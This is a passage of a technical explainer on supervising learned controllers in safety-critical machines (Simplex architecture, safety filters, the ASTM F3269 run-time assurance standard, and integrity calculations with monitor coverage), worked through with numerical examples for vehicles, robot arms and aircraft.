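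The engineer has now credited the camera with reducing the risk by a factor of 100, the maximum for a SIL 1 function, although nobody has assessed the camera. If new lighting or a bad retraining stops it working, demands return to ten a year. TR 5469 allows AI at level C to provide additional risk reduction, but only if the risk stays acceptable when the AI fails. Since the review, the camera no longer meets that condition, although the equipment has not changed.

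Workers may adapt as well. If the arm always slows before they reach it, they have less reason to check before stepping into the aisle. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information that the AI misses, and can lose the skills to run equipment without it. They also advise against using large language models to make safety decisions in industrial control.

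The maker can guard against this by calculating the demand rate as if the camera were switched off. The log should therefore include every time the camera slowed the arm for someone who would otherwise have triggered the scanner. If these events and the actual stops together happen more often than the safety calculation assumed, the scanner is adequate only while the camera works.

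## How does a conventional envelope bound a learned controller?

A protective stop suits a robot arm because people seldom enter its work area and cutting the power makes it safe. A self-driving car shares the road with other road users, so a stop triggered by anything nearby would keep it from driving. Engineers can instead put a supervisor between the learned controller and the brakes, throttle and steering. The supervisor passes on the controller's commands while the car can still stop in time, and overrides them just before it no longer can. Options (a) and (b) of TR 5469 both take this form.

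### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than deep learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to replace control software while it was running. The usual protection, having several computers vote, made this difficult. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the two old ones outvoted it and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded two and the new software had a bug, the two faulty computers outvoted the old one.

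The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues does not require its controllers to agree. A complex controller runs the plant, a simple trusted controller stands by, and decision logic monitors the plant's state. If the plant leaves its normal operating states, the trusted controller takes over before the plant reaches a state that causes damage or injury. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted any bugs they liked into the control software. According to Sha and colleagues, the audience's changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

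The best-known account of Simplex is Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. The verified program then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, whether a program or a person attempts the first sort.

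Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a steering command is correct. Sha's method lets a command through if the trusted controller could still cope with the resulting state. He gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

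This reasoning doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it can be a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers don't have to verify the supervisor again when the complex controller changes. This is a large advantage for a network that developers keep retraining. The paper adds that a supervisor is no substitute for having some confidence in the complex controller.

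### Why the supervisor has to act early

A fixed limit on each command does not protect a machine that has momentum. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't yet broken a rule against collisions, but no command can now prevent the crash. The supervisor therefore needs a stricter test than whether a rule has been broken.

That test uses an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. For a supervised car, the safety envelope must be invariant under the recovery function and contain no collision states, so the recovery function can keep the car safe from any state inside the envelope. The size of the envelope also depends on the recovery function, since a car with stronger brakes can safely come closer to the wall.

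Suppose a vehicle is heading for a stationary obstacle at v = 20 metres per second. Braking starts τ = 0.5 seconds after the supervisor orders it, and the brakes are guaranteed to slow the vehicle by at least a = 6 m/s². The distance it needs is

vτ + v²/(2a) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

The supervisor must order braking at that distance plus a margin. Part of the margin covers the time between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common method of shrinking the envelope by the most that the state can change in one time step. With ten checks a second, this part of the margin is 2 metres, the distance the vehicle travels between checks. The margin must also cover errors in measuring distance and speed.

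On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 metres to stop. If the supervisor still assumed 6 m/s² and braked at 43.3 metres, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 51 kilometres per hour, even though every part of the supervisor had worked as designed.

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, built a supervisor of this kind for delivery vehicles. The supervisor calculates a zone around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle and braking path, and a lidar (a laser distance sensor) checks the zone for obstacles. If the lidar detects one, the supervisor triggers emergency braking. They tried it on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track. Its safety requirement covers only stationary obstacles.

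Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, extends the same idea to moving traffic. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

vτ + ½pτ² + (v + pτ)²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

Here w is the speed of the car in front and b is the hardest it is assumed to brake. The formula takes the worst case for the following car, which accelerates at p throughout the delay and then brakes only at the guaranteed rate a. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with p = 3, a = 6 and b = 8 m/s², the gap is 10.4 + 38.5 − 25 = 23.9 metres. This gap can be shorter than 43.3 metres because the car in front also travels some distance while braking. If that car stops dead against a lorry, it decelerates faster than b, and 23.9 metres is not enough.

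### Switching to a backup or correcting each command

A Simplex supervisor gives control to either the learned controller or the recovery function, and the switch between them can be abrupt. If control returns to the learned controller as soon as the car is back inside the envelope, it may accelerate towards the obstacle again and trigger another intervention. Hobbs and colleagues call this repeated switching "chatter" and warn that it can wear out actuators. A latched supervisor avoids it by keeping the recovery function in control until a separate condition holds, for example that the vehicle has stopped or an operator has reset the system.

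The alternative is to filter every command, replacing it with the nearest safe one. The usual tool is a control barrier function, h, which is a number calculated from the state of the system. It is zero or more inside the envelope and negative outside it. The filter chooses the command closest to what the learned controller asked for, subject to

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the envelope h is large, so it may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. A system that starts inside and always obeys the condition therefore stays inside.

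For the vehicle on the dry road, h can be the distance to spare. If D is the distance that will remain when a command takes effect (at a steady 20 metres per second, the measured distance minus 10 metres), then h = D − v²/(2a). When the command is an acceleration u, h changes at the rate −v − vu/a, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

With α set to 0.5 per second, the filter allows the following at 20 metres per second.

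| Measured distance to obstacle | Distance to spare, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 66.7 m | 4 m/s² |
| 83.3 m | 40 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 63.3 m | 20 m | −3 m/s² (half braking) |
| 43.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

Inside the envelope, the filter never requires more than the guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², so an allowed command always exists. The filter responds more gently than a Simplex switch but starts earlier. At 83.3 metres it stops the vehicle from accelerating, while the switch would still do nothing. Raising α to 2 moves that point to 53.3 metres and makes the braking build up more sharply.

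For a car and a wall, h is a short formula, but engineers may be unable to find one for a machine with many joints or complicated aerodynamics. The supervisor can instead simulate the recovery function many times a second and check that it would end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) works this way, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. It keeps predicting where the aircraft would go if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and it carries out that manoeuvre when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. The predictions become more sensitive to errors as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

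### What happened when researchers filtered learned controllers

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested safety filters on a small simulated car as it learned two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then come safely to rest. There were no violations with this filter in five training runs on each task. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter. With either filter, the car's final scores matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

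The filter that had no violations used a learned fallback manoeuvre. The guarantee came from checking that the manoeuvre would bring the car to rest, so the manoeuvre didn't have to be reliable in every situation. However, the car was simulated, so its predicted motion could match its actual motion exactly.

Results are less clear-cut for robot arms in cluttered scenes. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applies a filter to π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Depth sensors map the occupied space, and the filter computes a function h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. It then applies the barrier condition at many points on the arm and on anything the arm holds. In simulated tabletop tasks, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%.

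The arm also completed more tasks with the filter than without it. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced an earlier filter called AEGIS, reports a similar gain and attributes it to the cluttered scenes, where an arm that hits an obstacle often fails its task too.

AEGIS protects only the gripper and assumes that obstacles stay still. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended it to the wrist and forearm and added tracking of one hazardous object. The new filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of simulated runs to 27.3%, averaged over six test conditions, including one in which the object stayed still. The share of runs that finished the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. The filter also reduced performance somewhat. When the object moved 150 millimetres away during the task, for example, the share of runs that finished the task,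 with or without a collision, fell from 65.4% to 58.5%. On a physical arm, the controller touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

These filters are useful, but their failure rates are far from what a safety function needs. Suppose every run in which the unfiltered arm would have collided counts as one demand, and the filter causes no new collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter then fails on about 11% of demands and Agarwal's on about 42%. Even SIL 1 requires less than 10%, and that limit applies only to low-demand use, which excludes an arm that needs correcting in most runs.

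### Does a tight envelope cancel the benefit of learning?

A supervisor that cannot measure the road's grip must always apply the limits for a wet road. If the car can detect obstacles 43.3 metres ahead, its speed limit is 14.7 metres per second instead of the 20 allowed on a dry road, however skilful the learned controller is. Allowances for sensor errors and delays shrink the envelope further, until the learned controller can do little that the simple one couldn't. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a supervisor where a simple controller would meet the requirements, and here it may be sensible to drop the learned controller.

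Oh and colleagues reply that filtering does not have to reduce performance. An ideal filter steps in only when a command would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. They prove that a controller trained behind such a filter can eventually perform as well as the best controller that never breaks the safety rule, because the filter blocks only commands that no safe controller could use. A controller trained without the filter, however, may keep producing commands that the filter rejects.

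According to the proof, the controller loses performance because the envelope engineers can build is smaller than the largest one possible. The difference can be large. Oh and colleagues report that the standard method of computing the largest safe set becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, and they had to approximate the set for their simulated car, which has more than 40 observed quantities. On the wet road, even the largest possible envelope is small if the grip is unknown and might be low, because it must be safe in every case. Only a better measurement of grip would enlarge it.

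Relaxing the envelope when conditions seem good has a poor record. *Safety with Agency* (2025) reviews filters that adjust their operating conditions to the robot's uncertainty about a nearby person's behaviour, and finds that they lack a clearly defined operational design domain and often have higher failure rates. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) acknowledges that driving a machine at its physical limits often requires a trade-off between performance and caution, which designers must settle for each task.

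The designers of Auto GCAS used an experiment to decide when it should intervene. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so an envelope that is too tight can result in no protection at all. Pilots can select smaller margins for low flying, but these give less protection.

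### What the guarantee assumes

The barrier condition is a mathematical guarantee about a model of the machine, so it applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. Engineers can allow for model errors by adding an unknown disturbance to the model and requiring the condition to hold for every disturbance up to a stated maximum size. For the vehicle, this could mean allowing for any braking rate between 3 and 6 m/s² and planning for 3. The guarantee then depends on the disturbance staying within the stated maximum, so it fails on a patch of ice that allows only 1 m/s².

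The actuators must also perform as modelled. If worn brakes provide 5 m/s² instead of 6, the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop, so if it brakes at 43.3 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter sets joint speeds, so their guarantee holds only if the arm's motor controllers follow those speeds closely enough.

An allowed command must also exist, and the filter must find it in time. This is easy to show with one obstacle and good brakes, but an arm between two obstacles may have no movement that satisfies every condition. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for failed calculations as a requirement for a safety filter. Agarwal's filter has no such fallback. When it finds no allowed command, it executes the learned controller's original command, so the protection disappears in the most constrained situations. For this reason, Agarwal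 presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

Finally, the supervisor needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the distance sensor overestimates the distance by 5%, the vehicle brakes about 2 metres late and reaches the obstacle at 5 metres per second. Outdated measurements have the same effect. Agarwal's filter updates the object's position every quarter of a second, and in that time an object moving at 50 millimetres per second travels 12.5 millimetres.

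A machine can easily measure its own speed and joint angles, but measuring the positions of other objects is much harder. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares learned filters that receive the obstacles' true positions with filters that work from camera images. The arms completed more tasks with the true positions and collided about as often or less. With images, collision rates stayed high on two of the tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the sensors supplying an outline that never understates an obstacle's size. If the sensors miss an obstacle, it does not appear in h, and a command that drives the arm into it can satisfy every condition.

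## What does the aircraft standard for run-time assurance require?

ASTM International publishes F3269, an aviation standard for bounding an untrusted controller with trusted parts. This method, called run-time assurance, follows the same principle as the Simplex architecture.

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only how unmanned aircraft fly. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) replaced it and covers aircraft systems generally, so engineers can apply it to a whole aircraft or only to its engine. The 2021 edition is still meant mainly for unmanned aircraft, but it can also be used for crewed aircraft and ground systems. ASTM still listed it as active in 2026.

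Certification normally depends on design-time assurance, which is evidence gathered before the aircraft flies that developers worked rigorously enough on each piece of software and hardware. F3269 offers run-time assurance as an alternative or a supplement. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind the standard's 2021 edition, which several of them helped to draft. They expect the standard to allow functions on aircraft that regulators would otherwise never accept, and to let manufacturers update those functions after certification with little repeat work.

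### The components

F3269 calls the untrusted part the complex function. It can be anything that was not developed using accepted aerospace practice, such as a neural network, software from the car industry or a bought-in autopilot with secret source code. A human pilot can also fill this role. Four kinds of trusted component surround the complex function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

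The input manager checks data before the other trusted components use it. For example, a compass heading stored as a 32-bit whole number could take any of about four billion values, so the input manager rejects anything outside 0 to 360 degrees. It also compares independent measurements using known physics. If the barometer shows the aircraft climbing while the satellite receiver shows it descending, at least one of them is wrong. The input manager must also report the accuracy, precision, delay and update rate of everything it passes on.

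The monitor and the recovery functions get their data only through the input manager. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the drafters debated how to route the complex function's output. In the published edition, that output goes straight to the switch, but the input manager checks it before it reaches the monitor.

The checks can catch a malformed value but can miss a plausible mistake. For example, a network may fail to detect another aircraft ahead, and its output that the sky is empty may still have the right format and contradict none of the aircraft's other measurements.

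The safety monitor checks the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. When it detects a problem, it signals which recovery function the switch should use. The switch responds only to the monitor and passes on exactly one function's output at a time. The designer must ensure that the changeover does not itself upset the aircraft.

When a system has several monitors, their recommendations can conflict. For example, a terrain monitor might recommend climbing while an airspace monitor recommends descending. The standard therefore requires the safety monitor to include an arbitrator, which could, for example, choose the recovery function with the lowest-risk outcome. Fenn and colleagues warn that choosing between several monitors and backups under uncertainty can become so complex that the arbitrator is as hard to assure as the network. They are more hopeful about cases where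 engineers can specify the decision rules precisely, because the rules may then be formally verifiable.

### Setting the trigger threshold

The standard uses two boundaries. The outer one, the predefined bounds, marks the limit of safe operation, and run-time assurance has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The inner one, the trigger threshold, is where the monitor starts a recovery. The gap between them must leave enough time for the recovery to work.

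According to ASTM's marked-up comparison of the two editions, the 2017 text divided that time into the delay in processing sensor data, the delay in deciding and switching, the delay before the recovery function begins to act, and the time taken by the manoeuvre itself.

Suppose a neural network flies a small survey aircraft that must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. The aircraft is descending at 5 metres per second, and the three delays are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. It drops 3 metres before the recovery begins. If the recovery function slows the descent by 2 m/s², it needs another 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 metres to level off. With a safety margin of 3 metres, the threshold is

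50 + 3 + 6.25 + 3 ≈ 62 metres

At 10 metres per second, the same calculation gives 84 metres. A fixed threshold has to suit the fastest descent, so it would interrupt a slow and harmless descent at 84 metres too. The standard also allows a dynamic threshold, which the monitor recalculates from the current descent rate. This avoids many unnecessary interventions, but the threshold's accuracy depends on the measurements, and ASTM notes that dynamic thresholds may need an extra margin. A larger margin causes more false alarms. The designer has to choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and write that rate into the specification.

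Returning control to the complex function can cause chatter, or frequent switching. In one of the standard's scenarios, the complex function resumes control as soon as its output is back within the threshold. The standard calls for designers to prevent chatter but does not prescribe a method.

The usual method is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. This slows the cycle but does not end it. For example, the recovery function might take over at 62 metres and keep control until the aircraft has climbed to 80 metres. If the aircraft then descends again under the network's control at 5 metres per second, the next intervention comes at least 3.6 seconds later.

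The 2017 edition treated repeated interventions during one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. It also described "terminal" recovery functions, which keep control until the flight ends. The 2021 edition requires the monitor to be able to return control to the complex function, but notes that this may sometimes be undesirable.

### Coverage

In F3269, coverage means the set of operating points at which the arrangement can protect the aircraft. An operating point could be a combination of height, speed and sensor range. Engineers first find every point at which they can show, by conventional design evidence, that at least one recovery function would keep the aircraft safe. They then find every point at which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Coverage is the overlap:

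D<sub>RTA</sub> = (D<sub>RF1</sub> ∪ D<sub>RF2</sub> ∪ …) ∩ (D<sub>M1</sub> ∪ D<sub>M2</sub> ∪ …)

Each D<sub>RF</sub> is the set of points that one recovery function can handle, and each D<sub>M</sub> is the set that one monitor can handle.

Suppose a delivery drone has a laser altimeter that works up to 100 metres and a satellite-based monitor that works above that height. Its recovery functions are a simple controller that can land it from up to 20 metres and a parachute that needs 50 metres to open.

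| Height | Working monitor | Working recovery function | May the learned controller fly here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | Laser altimeter | Immediate landing | Yes |
| 20–50 m | Laser altimeter | None | No |
| 50–100 m | Laser altimeter | Parachute | Yes |
| Above 100 m | Satellite-based monitor | Parachute | Yes |

The standard forbids using the arrangement outside the conditions it covers. The manufacturer could cover the band between 20 and 50 metres by fitting a parachute that opens faster, or by having a trusted controller fly the drone through that band on every take-off and landing.

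The formula requires only that some monitor and some recovery function work at each point. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery function. For example, if a monitor detects that the drone is about to leave its permitted area, the parachute is a poor remedy because the wind could carry the drone over the boundary.

Coverage in this sense is different from diagnostic coverage, the fraction of dangerous failures that a monitor detects in time. A height monitor detects every failure that brings the drone too low, whatever went wrong inside the network, but it doesn't detect a failure where the network holds the correct height and flies into another aircraft. Because the drone can have full coverage for one hazard and none for another, engineers need to repeat the analysis for each hazard.

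Engineers also need a way to detect when the drone leaves the covered region. Height is easy to measure, but if coverage depends on what the camera sees, they have to completely define the scenes in which the network works. Fenn and colleagues consider this problematic for perception. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar images also use machine learning.

### Which assurance level does each part need?

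F3269 requires the trusted components to meet the assurance level that the function itself would need. If a failure of the function could be catastrophic, the function would require DAL A, and so would the monitor, switch, input manager and recovery functions. The recovery functions may perform worse than the network, but they must be safe throughout the network's operating range. The standard does not set a minimum assurance level for the network.

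The required level can be much lower when an accident would harm few people. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of unmanned cargo flights over unpopulated areas. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the run-time assurance system ends the flight so that the aircraft cannot reach people. European rules for such operations scale the development requirements to the risk of each mission.

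At DAL A, the standard's approach conflicts with existing development practice. Fenn and colleagues find that current processes attach three conditions to a DAL A wrapper, their term for the monitors, switch and backups together:

- The learned function must itself reach at least DAL C.
- The monitor must correctly detect all of the learned function's failure conditions, in all operating conditions.
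- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

The first condition makes the standard much less appealing. A manufacturer might choose F3269 because a bought-in autopilot has no development records, but without those records the manufacturer cannot show DAL C. For neural networks, there has been no agreed way to show any level. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that manufacturers could get partial credit for whatever assurance work they have done on the complex function. That would reward careful development of a network, but it does not establish what would count as DAL C evidence for one.

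Designers can also take credit for the architecture only once. If they have already reduced a guidance system from DAL A to DAL C because an independent DAL A system can take over from it, they cannot add a second wrapper inside the guidance system to reduce the network below DAL C.

Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet the second condition. Whether they are right seems to depend on the hazard. For the survey aircraft, flying too low is dangerous whatever the cause, and a trusted height measurement reveals it, so the monitor does not need a list of the network's internal failure modes. If the hazard is hitting a balloon that only the network's camera could detect, the monitor has nothing to compare with the network's answer, and the condition looks unachievable.

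Engineers can in principle meet the third condition by keeping the monitor separate from the network, but the common shortcut of sharing inputs can break that separation. Software often processes camera images before the network uses them. If the monitor uses the same processed images, a fault in that software can cause errors in both. Engineers would then have to develop the software to the same assurance level as the monitor, or give the monitor its own inputs.

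### What regulators accept

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the two main regulators as they stood in 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not initially accept applications with learned components at DAL A or B. Developers must also train any learned components before use, on labelled examples. EASA does not allow a learned component a lower DAL just because it is part of a larger system. Read strictly, this rules out even the arrangement in Fenn and colleagues' conditions, a DAL C network inside a DAL A wrapper.

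In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A learned controller flying an unmanned aircraft by itself would probably belong in Level 3. The draft is guidance rather than a rule, and its consultation closed in August 2026.

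The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Its first example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a DAL D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without much risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA did not relax the requirements even though the network was only one part of the software.

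The FAA's initial approvals will also exclude networks that keep learning in flight, although an FAA software specialist contributed an example of one to the appendices of F3269. In the example, an autopilot learns as it flies, a recovery function bounds it, and the pilot can disengage the whole system.

A joint committee of the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a separate standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, to cover the development of the network itself. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only non-adaptive networks trained on labelled examples, up to DAL C. The committee had about 1,800 comments to address from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

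If the new standard is published in that form, it could supply the DAL C evidence that Fenn and colleagues' first condition requires. It would not help meet their second condition, complete detection of failures, and EASA would still have to permit the lower level for the network. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and not enough on measuring the finished one.

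### Tests on the ground and in the air

The best operational evidence for run-time assurance comes from Auto GCAS, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example. It treats the pilot as untrusted because a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness, even though the licence is some evidence of reliability. The pilot gets control back when the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

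The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS on F-16s since 2014, and it has saved more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that a monitor and a simple recovery manoeuvre can work in service, but a count of saves does not give a failure rate because it leaves out the times the system was needed and failed. Alert pilots rarely come close enough to the ground to trigger it, whereas a learned controller might fly to the edge of the envelope on every sortie. The supervisor would then have to intervene far more often and would have more opportunities to fail.

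Tests with learned controllers have been smaller. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew over two decades with an adaptive controller. The controller's neural network learned how the real aircraft differed from its mathematical model, and a human safety pilot acted as the recovery function for any adverse behaviour.

In 2020, Cofer and colleagues published a demonstration of run-time assurance for taxiing, using an architecture based on the 2017 edition of F3269. A neural network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the runway's centreline and which way it was pointing. Several kinds of monitor checked the system, and the architecture kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective.

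Taxiing suits run-time assurance because an aircraft on the ground can usually brake to a stop. The monitor can also be cruder than the network. A position measurement accurate to 5 metres is too imprecise for following a centreline, but it can show that an aircraft is drifting towards the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway.

The most demanding flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The research agency DARPA reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the programme. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off but did not need to during the dogfights.

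The flights show how quickly engineers can change an untrusted controller when a trusted backup is available, which is one of the benefits claimed in F3269. They provide much less evidence about whether automatic monitors could replace the safety pilots, because a trained test pilot can look out of the window and judge that a manoeuvre is becoming dangerous, while an automatic monitor can respond only to what its designers specified and its sensors measure. The agents also used reinforcement learning, which the first issue of ARP6983 will not cover.

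Auto GCAS has a much easier detection task than a dogfighting aircraft because terrain does not move and surveyors have already mapped it. The monitor needs only a stored map and the aircraft's position and motion, so it does not have to recognise anything.

For example, suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. It takes one second to react and roll level, losing 100 metres of height. It then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of about 4g, following a curve with a radius of 200²/(4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,020 metres. It loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres before levelling out. The system must therefore act at least 237 metres above the ground beneath the recovery path, plus a margin for errors in the map and the measured position.

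The whole recovery takes about 3.7 seconds. Terrain stays still in that time, but another aircraft flying at the same speed covers about 730 metres and may turn. To avoid that aircraft, the monitor has to detect it, because no map shows where it is, and then allow for every path it might take. Even a stationary obstacle such as a new radio mast poses part of this problem, because Auto GCAS cannot avoid it until someone adds it to the map.

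## How is the integrity of a supervised system worked out?

A monitor that has to detect other aircraft, or people on a road, will miss some of them, but it may still prevent most accidents. A short calculation gives the integrity that can be claimed for a learned channel and its supervisor together.

### The basic sum

Suppose a learned channel drives a delivery vehicle and a supervisor can override it with an emergency stop. When the learned channel gives a dangerous command, an accident follows if the monitor misses the command, or if the monitor catches it but the stop fails. The supervisor can also cause an accident by itself, for example by braking hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. Adding these together gives

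accident rate = λ × [(1 − c) + c × r] + s

Here λ is the number of dangerous commands per hour, and c is the diagnostic coverage, the share of those commands that the monitor detects in time. The recovery function fails with probability r on each demand, and s is the rate at which the supervisor's own actions cause accidents. The sum somewhat overestimates the accident rate because it counts every uncorrected command as an accident, although some pedestrians will get out of the way.

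Take a learned channel that gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, a monitor that detects 99% of them, and an emergency stop that fails once in 10,000 demands. Leaving out s for now, the rate is

0.001 × [0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001] ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The system just misses SIL 1, the lowest level, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. This calculation treats the learned channel and the supervisor as one safety function that keeps the vehicle from hitting people. Nearly all of the dangerous failure rate comes from the 1% of commands that the monitor misses, so improving the monitor would reduce the rate much more than improving the emergency stop.

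| Coverage | Dangerous failures per hour | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | None |
| 90% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | None |
| 99% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | None, by a small margin |
| 99.9% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

SIL 2 needs coverage of about 99.91%. SIL 3 cannot be achieved even with perfect detection, because the emergency stop itself fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

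The last term, s, can outweigh the benefit of high coverage. If the supervisor brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 500 leads to a rear-end collision, s is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is too high for SIL 2 whatever the coverage. Making a monitor more sensitive usually raises both c and s, so beyond some point it makes the vehicle less safe.

The first three coverage figures in the table are the IEC 61508 thresholds for low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%) coverage. Engineers apply these bands to hardware, where they work well because the parts rarely fail. If a relay fails dangerously once in a million hours, 99% coverage leaves 10⁻⁸ undetected failures per hour. The learned channel in the example fails 1,000 times as often, so even 99% coverage doesn't bring it to SIL 1.

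Once in 1,000 hours is not an especially harsh assumption. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous vehicles, give an example in which the automation disengaged, or gave up control, 110 times in 1.4 million miles. These data support a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, compared with about two for conventional vehicles in the United States. At 30 miles per hour, 89 crashes per million miles is about 2.7 per 1,000 hours. The data are old and not every disengagement prevents a crash, so current vehicles should do better, but a developer still has to show by how much.

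Combining monitors can raise coverage if they catch different failures. In tests on a vision-based landing system, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that combining different types of monitor gave nearly the sum of their separate gains. On deliberately corrupted images, however, almost all of the gain came from the monitor for out-of-distribution inputs.

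### What retraining does to the monitor

The calculation is appealing partly because it seems to save testing. By the rule of three, it takes about three million accident-free hours to show directly that accidents happen less than once in a million hours. It takes only about 3,000 hours to show that the learned channel is dangerous less than once in 1,000 hours, and about 3,000 dangerous situations without a miss to show 99.9% coverage. After retraining the channel, engineers would only have to measure λ again.

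Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution illusory because coverage depends on which mistakes the learned channel makes. For example, in 10,000 hours a channel might fail to brake for nine parked cars and one pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. If the monitor always stops the vehicle for parked cars but saves only half of such pedestrians, its coverage is 95% and the vehicle has 0.5 accidents on average. After retraining, the channel might miss one parked car and two pedestrians in the same time. Dangerous commands have fallen from ten to three, but coverage has dropped to 67% and the average number of accidents has doubled to one. An engineer who reused the old coverage figure would have predicted 0.15.

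Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated city. They trained a neural network to drive, saved it at five stages of training, and paired each version with the same supervisor, which used conventional lidar processing and emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 test scenarios without the supervisor. The researchers then replayed the drives and let the supervisor brake in the last two seconds before each crash.

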